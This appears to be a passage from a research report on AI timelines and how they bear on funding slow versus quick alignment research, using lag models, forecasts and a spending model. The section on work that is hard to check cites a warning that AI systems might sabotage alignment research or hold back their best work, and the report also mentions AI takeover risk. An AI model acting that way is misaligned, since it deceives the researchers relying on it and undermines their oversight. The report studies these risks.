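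Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, if nobody slows down. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback for a later date.

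Ord's forecast is much broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years. Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. In an August interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord still gave 2038 but could not rule out arrival within nine months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the longest forecast, from a panel of experts surveyed in April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an affordable system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters,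 people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Because the experts also left a 20 percent chance of no AGI this century, their figures imply roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

There is some reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel does. The experts answered six months before METR's report. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated its speed the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. But we can't infer from errors over 18 months how many years to take off a date of 2050.

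These forecasts also predict different events. An AI that does research better than people could exist inside one company for some time before the world changes. The relevant date for the formula is the last one at which new alignment knowledge could still affect the outcome. Ord's definition comes closest to this because it covers AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong. The panel's definition requires a commercial product at a reasonable price, which might come later.

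### What the forecasts imply for slow research

The next table applies the formula to four forecasts. The first gives half its weight to arrival in one year and half to Ord's forecast, which might suit someone who can't decide between Ord and the AI Futures Project. For Ord and the expert panel, the calculation uses smooth curves fitted to the dates they reported, with 2026 as year 0. It stops at year 50, where the estimated lags end. The first three columns of results are percentages of peak effect.

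| Forecast | Geometric | Gamma, peak in year 13 | Gamma, peak in year 24 | Peak effect the slowest research needs, relative to geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half in one year, half Ord's forecast | 54 | 20 | 10 | 5.4 times |
| Mixed forecast (3, 8 and 20 years) | 40 | 41 | 18 | 2.2 times |
| Ord | 22 | 39 | 20 | 1.1 times |
| Expert panel | 7 | 33 | 32 | 0.2 times |

On Ord's forecast, there is almost no reason to prefer quick research to the slowest kind if both would have the same peak effect. On the panel's forecast, the slowest kind is preferable even if its peak effect is only a quarter as large. But for someone who strongly believes transformative AI will arrive next year, slow projects have to be several times better than quick ones to be worth choosing.

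Research that peaks after about 13 years does at least as well as the alternatives in every row except the first. It matures soon enough for many of the possible arrival dates and has lost little of its value by the later ones. This result depends less on the exact forecast than the results for the two extremes.

The figures for quick research under late arrival are low only because the geometric model depreciates 96 percent of the research within 20 years. If quick alignment research stays useful for longer than that, it is a better investment than the table suggests.

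### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a fuller model of the same problem. They asked how fast a funder with about $4 billion for AI safety should spend it. In their model the funder can buy research or influence over AI developers, and any unspent money earns interest. With their central values for the main parameters, the three stocks change as follows:

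dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I
dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R
dI/dt = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c(t) − 0.25I

M is money and r is its growth rate, which starts at 20 percent a year and falls toward 8.5 percent. R is the stock of research, I is the stock of influence, and x_R and x_I are yearly spending on each. The exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 on spending represent diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget produces only 23 percent more research per year. The factor c(t) falls over time because more groups compete to influence AI companies.

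Research and influence combine into "preparedness", S:

S = [γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the importance of research relative to influence, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. The probability that things go well if AGI arrives at time t is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

The funder chooses a spending schedule to make the overall probability of success as large as possible:

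U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

The last factor is a 2 percent discount rate for other catastrophes that might make the work useless. The structure is similar to the arrival-date formula's, since both multiply the probability of each date by what people know at that date. The main difference is the S-curve, on which a little more research helps most in the steep middle and hardly at all on the flat lower part, where success is very unlikely. The arrival-date formula instead treats an extra unit of usable knowledge as equally valuable at every date.

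Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three levels of difficulty and three forecasts. The levels differ mainly in the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, which was 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium and 4 percent in the hard. The table gives the approximate share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
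|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 percent | 18 percent | 15 percent |
| Medium | 30 percent | 12 percent | 10 percent |
| Hard | 35 percent | 8 percent | 5 to 6.5 percent |

They estimated that actual spending at the time was no more than 3 percent a year. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39 percent in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2 percent in the hard case with a 2050 median. These are relative increases, so a 20 percent chance would rise to about 28 percent in the medium case and 20.3 percent in the hard case.

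The case for the high rates is weaker than it appears from the table. Cook estimated the model's 40 or so parameters and reports spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". A later version of the calculation drew nearly all the parameters at random from plausible ranges to find a single spending rate that did well across them. The best was 4 to 6 percent a year, or about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. That is still above actual spending, but far below 35 percent. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is its poor treatment of research that other people pay for.

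The forecasts are also dated. Even the shortest has a median arrival date eight years ahead, with little probability of arrival in the first few years. None of the nine cases includes a 50% chance of arrival within 14 months.

### Betting on long timelines

Cook and Corlouer also asked whether a funder who expects AGI soon should ever save money for the less likely case that it comes late. The argument for saving is that little can be done in a few years, so the money would do more good with more time. In their model, saving was only occasionally the best plan. It required a very low chance of success now, a steep improvement that the funder could reach within a few decades, and a low discount rate. Influence also had to be either unimportant or unlikely to become much more expensive. In their example with a median AGI date of 2030, the chance of success at the start was 0.1 percent.

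The model has only one kind of research, so it can't compare slow research with saving, and this result isn't evidence against slow research. In the model, a funder bets on late arrival by saving, and can still spend the money if AGI suddenly looks close. A six-month warning that let the funder spend a tenth of the remaining money raised the value of the best plan by 36 percent. A half-finished theory is harder to put to another use, so slow research is a riskier bet on late arrival than saving. But saving produces no knowledge, and it may be impossible to buy slow research later at any price.

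### What a gestation lag would change

That one kind of research has no gestation lag, because the equation for R adds this year's spending to the stock immediately. The lag weight after s years is therefore e^(−0.03s), which is the geometric model again with a depreciation rate of 3 percent instead of the usual 15 percent. A unit of research keeps 86 percent of its initial effect after 5 years and 55 percent after 20.

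Even the 3 percent rate may be too low. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1 and 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, which implies a loss of 4 to 16 percent a year over 28 years. Some research is less tied to current systems, so a lower rate for the whole stock of research is defensible, though it is still a guess.

Under the mixed forecast, in which transformative AI arrives in 3, 8 or 20 years, leaving out the gestation lag can greatly overstate the value of research done today. With no gestation lag and 3 percent annual depreciation, that research is worth 80 percent of its peak effect. If it has no effect for five years and then depreciates at the same rate, it is worth 40 percent. With a ten-year gestation lag, it is worth 15 percent. A high depreciation rate can't substitute for the lag, because depreciation reduces the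 value of research most when AI arrives late, while a gestation lag removes the value when AI arrives early.

To add the delay, one would replace x_R(t) in the equation for R with x_R(t − g), where g is the gestation lag in years. Each possible arrival date then has a spending deadline g years earlier, after which new funding comes too late to help. With a five-year lag, the deadline for the 3-year case passed two years ago, the deadline for the 8-year case is three years away, and the deadline for the 20-year case is 15 years away.

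This would probably push the optimal schedule in two directions. If transformative AI is likely to arrive within the lag, research spending achieves very little, and the funder should move money to influence or to quicker research. If arrival is more likely after 10 or 20 years, the funder should pay for slow research sooner than the present model recommends, because money left to earn interest may be spent too late to help. Total spending could rise or fall, but its order would change, with slow research first and influence, which loses about a fifth of its value each year, closer to the arrival date.

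A late warning would also be less useful for research. Cook and Corlouer partly allow for this by assuming that doubling the research budget in the last months adds less than 4 percent to the rate of progress.

They also tried a second model, closer to slow investment. The community has a stock of skills, people and trust that grows by itself, at first by 40 percent a year, and can convert some of it into direct work that quickly goes out of date. For medians of 2040 and 2050, the best plan converts no more than about 3 percent of the stock a year at first. For a 2030 median, it converts 5 to 10 percent. Building capacity first is therefore worthwhile when there is time for it to grow. But direct work still takes effect immediately, so this model also has no gestation lag for the research itself.

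## Whether short timelines should count against slow alignment research

A funder who drops slow alignment research because transformative AI looks close is assuming more than the arrival-date formula contains. The full argument has four premises:

1. The lags that economists have measured are a fair guide to alignment research.
2. The arrival date is near.
3. Research that is unfinished at that date is worth little.
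4. The same effort would do more good in faster work.

If any of these assumptions fails, the case for cutting slow research becomes much weaker. Someone could expect transformative AI in three years and still fund a slow theoretical project, because AI systems might finish it in time or because no quicker project has a real chance of success.

### Which parts of the lag carry over

Slow adoption by farmers accounts for part of the agricultural lag, but adoption should be much faster for alignment research. Only a few companies train the most capable AI systems, and any of them can change its training methods without persuading the others.

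Farmers typically take 5 to 10 years to adopt a new crop variety, but alignment research has only a few users and could mostly skip this stage. If the slowest farm curve were moved 5 to 10 years earlier, research would reach 9 to 45 percent of its peak effect after five years, instead of 0.2 percent. This calculation is crude, because slow adoption spreads benefits out as well as delaying them, but a large part of the discount at short horizons seems to come from adoption.

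The time needed to reach a usable idea may not shrink in the same way. CERN's suppliers took five to eight years to start filing more patents, even though they dealt directly with its scientists. Academic computer science, the field closest to alignment research that has an estimate, had a lag of five to ten years from publication.

Adoption is also riskier when a method has few potential users. If a tenth of farms plant a better seed, the country gets roughly a tenth of the benefit, but if the one company that builds transformative AI ignores an alignment method, it may not matter how many others use it.

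National estimates are also a poor guide to a single project. Suppose half the projects in a budget pay off in year 4 and half in year 20. The average delay is 12 years, so a funder who expects transformative AI in year 8 and relies on the average would reject every project, including the half that would be ready in time. A project's own plan is better evidence, even allowing for researchers' optimism about deadlines.

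If timelines are short, the estimated value of slow research also depends on the early part of the lag curve, where the two gamma estimates for US farming differ most in proportion. It is reasonable to expect a new theory to take five years or more to become useful, but the near-zero value of a project under the slowest curve is too uncertain to justify rejecting it.

### How near the arrival date is

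Ord argues that people should plan for a broad range of timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. Even forecasters known for short timelines tend to spread their probabilities widely. In a forecast that Ord cites, Daniel Kokotajlo named 2028 as the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27 percent chance that this would happen by then. Kokotajlo gave a 37 percent chance that it would happen after the next US presidential term, which ends in January 2033.

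That forecast predates METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the report strong evidence for shorter timelines, because AI was already better at AI research, and improving faster, than Davidson had realised. Davidson updated only moderately on whether progress would keep accelerating once AI had fully automated the research, and still found either outcome plausible. Late dates have probably become less likely since Ord wrote, but they remain possible.

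A late arrival of transformative AI would also change which research is useful. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before the essay. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, methods designed for today's systems may not apply to it. Quick research could therefore lose much of its value in the same cases where slow research has time to mature.

Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for short AI timelines, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may be betting on them too heavily. A person's best option is often several times better than the next, so Ord guesses that if the best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. This guess fits the earlier calculations, in which the slowest research needed between 0.2 and 5.4 times the peak effect of quick research,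 depending on the forecast.

### Handing unfinished work to AI

Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in the LessWrong post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that unfinished research can still be valuable. AI systems may soon do alignment research themselves, and people could direct them towards a half-developed theory. Without one, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to study. It can therefore make sense to work now on subjects that would take human researchers decades to make practical.

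The main example of slow alignment research is agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. The argument matters less for methods of inspecting or controlling current language models, which may be useful soon anyway. It can hold even if timelines are short, but it requires a period in which AI can do good alignment research before it becomes dangerous.

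Suppose the arrival date is year 5 and AI makes research five times faster from year 2. A project started now gets two years at normal speed and three at five times that speed, the equivalent of 17 years at normal speed. On the slowest farm curve, this raises the project's effect at year 5 from 0.2 percent of its peak to 63 percent. The table shows the results for other speeds as a percentage of each curve's peak. Like the arrival-date formula, these calculations are illustrations made for this report.

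| Research speed from year 2 | Equivalent years by year 5 | Gamma, peak in year 13 | Gamma, peak in year 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 34 | 0.2 |
| 2 times | 8 | 72 | 3 |
| 3 times | 11 | 96 | 14 |
| 5 times | 17 | 86 | 63 |

The year-13 curve does slightly worse at the highest speed because faster research also makes old findings obsolete sooner.

These figures hold the arrival date fixed, which is reasonable only if the forecast already accounts for AI speeding up its own development. Suppose it doesn't, and AI development also becomes five times faster in year 2. The remaining three years of development then take about seven months. Alignment research does the equivalent of three years' work in that time, so its total is five years, the same as if neither had sped up. In the comments on Vladimir_Nesov's post, Lucas Teixeira argued that the speed of alignment research matters only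 relative to the speed of AI development.

The example also exaggerates the benefit of starting now. If the money were spent in year 2, when the speed-up begins, the research would have had the equivalent of 15 years to develop by year 5 and would reach 45 percent of its peak. Spending it two years earlier adds only 18 percentage points, because AI could do those two years of work in about five months. The better reason to start now is that human researchers may choose directions that AI would not have chosen on its own.

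### What AI has sped up so far

The largest speed-up has been in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. That is over 60 times the earlier average rate. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

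AI can also do this work with little computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them, or 9 percent. On average, each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a subscription service. But because the model produced results on so few of the problems, a funder can't assume that AI will solve the particular problem an alignment theory depends on.

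New proofs can also take a long time to become useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results, but expects some of the ideas to have practical value once mathematicians understand them, unless people also leave understanding and applying them to AI. AI has shortened the time to find a proof, but there is little evidence yet that it has shortened the time from proof to use.

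The speed-up in AI research is smaller. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly a doubling, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

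Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would prevent extra research labour from speeding up progress. Such a shortage could still slow progress later. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if it doesn't keep accelerating. At two to three times the speed from year 2, the slowest research would reach 3 to 14 percent of peak by year 5, far below the 63 percent in the fivefold case. Theoretical alignment research needs fewer large experiments than AI development, so it might speed up more, but a fivefold gain within two years is an optimistic assumption.

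AI has also improved most where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public AI models on mostly software tasks for METR. The length of task they could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

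Models did much worse on the tasks in the same update that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research on the theory of goals and decisions depends heavily on this kind of judgement, so AI's record in mathematics probably overstates how quickly it could currently advance that research.

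### Work that is hard to check or must be done in order

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate improves a number, such as a model's score on a test. In ordinary empirical science, researchers have to interpret results but can run further experiments, and in mathematics they can check proofs. What Carlsmith calls conceptual research includes philosophy and much of the work on how a future AI might escape human control. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, and they have often failed to agree.

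A slow theoretical project may involve both mathematics and conceptual work. Someone might prove, for example, that a certain kind of agent never resists correction. A computer could check the proof, but researchers would still have to judge whether any real AI system resembles that agent. If AI can soon prove theorems quickly, human theorists should probably spend more of their time until then on definitions and on deciding which theorems would matter.

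Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that AI can automate the empirical part of alignment research. AI could then run many experiments on ways to check conceptual work, such as having AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. But Carlsmith warns that AI systems with goals of their own might sabotage the research or hold back their best work. Sabotage would be hardest to detect in conceptual research, the part of a theory that most needs outside checks. Even if the AI systems were trustworthy, there might not be enough time for them to do the research.

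Some research also has to be done in sequence. Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of a project five times faster but leaves the other tenth at its old pace, and the two kinds of work alternate. Ten years of work then takes 2.8 years, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. In the example with arrival in year 5, the slowest research would reach 25 percent of peak instead of 63 percent, or only 1.5 percent if AI could speed up just half of the project. Adding more AI researchers wouldn't help with steps that depend on earlier ones.

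This is a reason to begin with the parts of alignment research that AI can't speed up. In a comment on Vladimir_Nesov's post, avturchin gave the example of research on ageing. Much of that work is collecting data on very slow processes, and the more of this data scientists have already collected, the easier it will be for AI to take over the research. The equivalent in alignment might be training people who can judge a theory, which also takes years.

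### Whether the laboratories would pursue it

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Vladimir_Nesov that AI researchers will work on an agenda only if somebody assigns them to it. The leaders of AI companies, or AI systems they trust, will make that decision, and if they don't take an agenda seriously, all the human work on it may be wasted. Jurkovic concluded that human researchers should focus on making their agendas credible and having a widely accepted account of how the work would reduce risk, and should put off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy.

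John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought company leaders would matter much less. Several companies had models of nearly the same quality, and if even one kept selling access, outsiders could use AI on whatever agenda they liked. They would mainly need to learn how to use it well.

Teixeira objected that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought they might stop selling their best models, for example if the models became too useful for cyberattacks. Ruthenis added that when progress is fast, being 90 days behind could mean using a far weaker model.

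The evidence from 2026 mostly supports these objections. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, notes that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and estimates that they use about 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as outsiders do. But the public models are also strong. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Public models may be enough to develop theoretical ideas that need little computing power, though a company would still have to adopt the result.

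### Whether faster work would do more good

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter on Vladimir_Nesov's post, estimated that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. A half-finished paper on decision theory would be more useful than nothing to an AI doing alignment research, but the people who wrote it could have spent the time monitoring current AI systems or working on policy. If the theory is wrong, it could also mislead the AI. Charbel-Raphaël also suspects some motivated reasoning, since theorists have an interest in believing that their work remains valuable.

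The tenfold figure is a guess, and it is larger than the disadvantage in any of the four earlier forecasts. It also seems to compare slow work with the best quick work, but the next dollar may fund weaker quick work. In Cook and Corlouer's model, returns to research spending diminish quickly. If two separate fields followed that pattern and one had ten times the other's funding, an extra dollar would achieve about a fifth as much in the larger field. A shortage of money for slow research could therefore offset much of its disadvantage.

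In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord gave a general reason to postpone specific research. People understand distant threats poorly, so their early work may address the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought such research could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He thought it better to start by recruiting people, building skills and working out what to study. At the time, the median expert in a survey expected roughly human-level AI in 2040.

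Ord made an exception for research that needs many successive steps, because adding people later can't fully make up for a late start. But Ord was unsure how much of a head start this justified, and the examples from business suggested a couple of years at most.

If transformative AI arrives in two or three years, researchers can already see roughly what kind of system it will be, so quick work on current models is well aimed. If it arrives in 15 years, they can do much of the quick work later, when they know which systems matter, but work on a theory that takes 15 years to develop must start now unless AI speeds it up greatly. So if arrival is late, a funder should compare slow research now with quick research later, and quick research done today is less valuable than the arrival-date formula implies.

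The formula also assumes that an extra unit of knowledge is equally valuable at every arrival date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, defines leverage as the impact an effort would have given a particular timeline. Many believe leverage is higher on short timelines because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk of AI takeover is greater.

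Forethought gives several considerations against this. The effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, a rate that would multiply its resources by two to six over eight years. Preventing an AI takeover may also be worth more if society has had longer to deal with other dangers, such as a small group seizing power. Forethought estimates that a future without AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if AI fully automates AI research by 2035 instead of 2027, but that the value would fall again if the date were 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence.

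Forethought concludes that people working to reduce the risk of takeover probably have the most leverage if full automation is 2 to 10 years away. Researchers who can start immediately have the most leverage at the short end of that range, while funders have more at the long end because large sums are hard to spend well quickly.

Under the mixed forecast of 3, 8 and 20 years, the slowest research needs a peak effect about 2.2 times as large as that of quick research to be worth as much. This ratio rises to about 2.8 with the midpoints of Forethought's estimates for the value of the future, and to 5.5 if knowledge is three times as valuable in the 3-year case as in the other two. High leverage on short timelines can therefore be a serious argument against slow research, but nobody has measured that leverage.

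*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, a short online post, argues for slow research even if AI is unlikely to arrive late. If no method can reduce the risk within the next few years, quick research won't help if AI arrives early. People should therefore choose projects that would help if it arrives late, even if they probably won't have time to finish them.

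The post's author doesn't accept the premise that no near-term method can work, and a commenter added that nobody could be confident of it because people had tried so few. But a weaker premise may be enough to favor slow research. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving early. A slow project raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point if AI arrives late, and does nothing if it arrives early. A quick project adds 0.1 points if AI arrives late. The slow project is still better unless the quick one adds more than about 0.23 points when AI arrives early. Two funders with the same short timelines could therefore reasonably make opposite choices if they disagree about how well near-term methods work.
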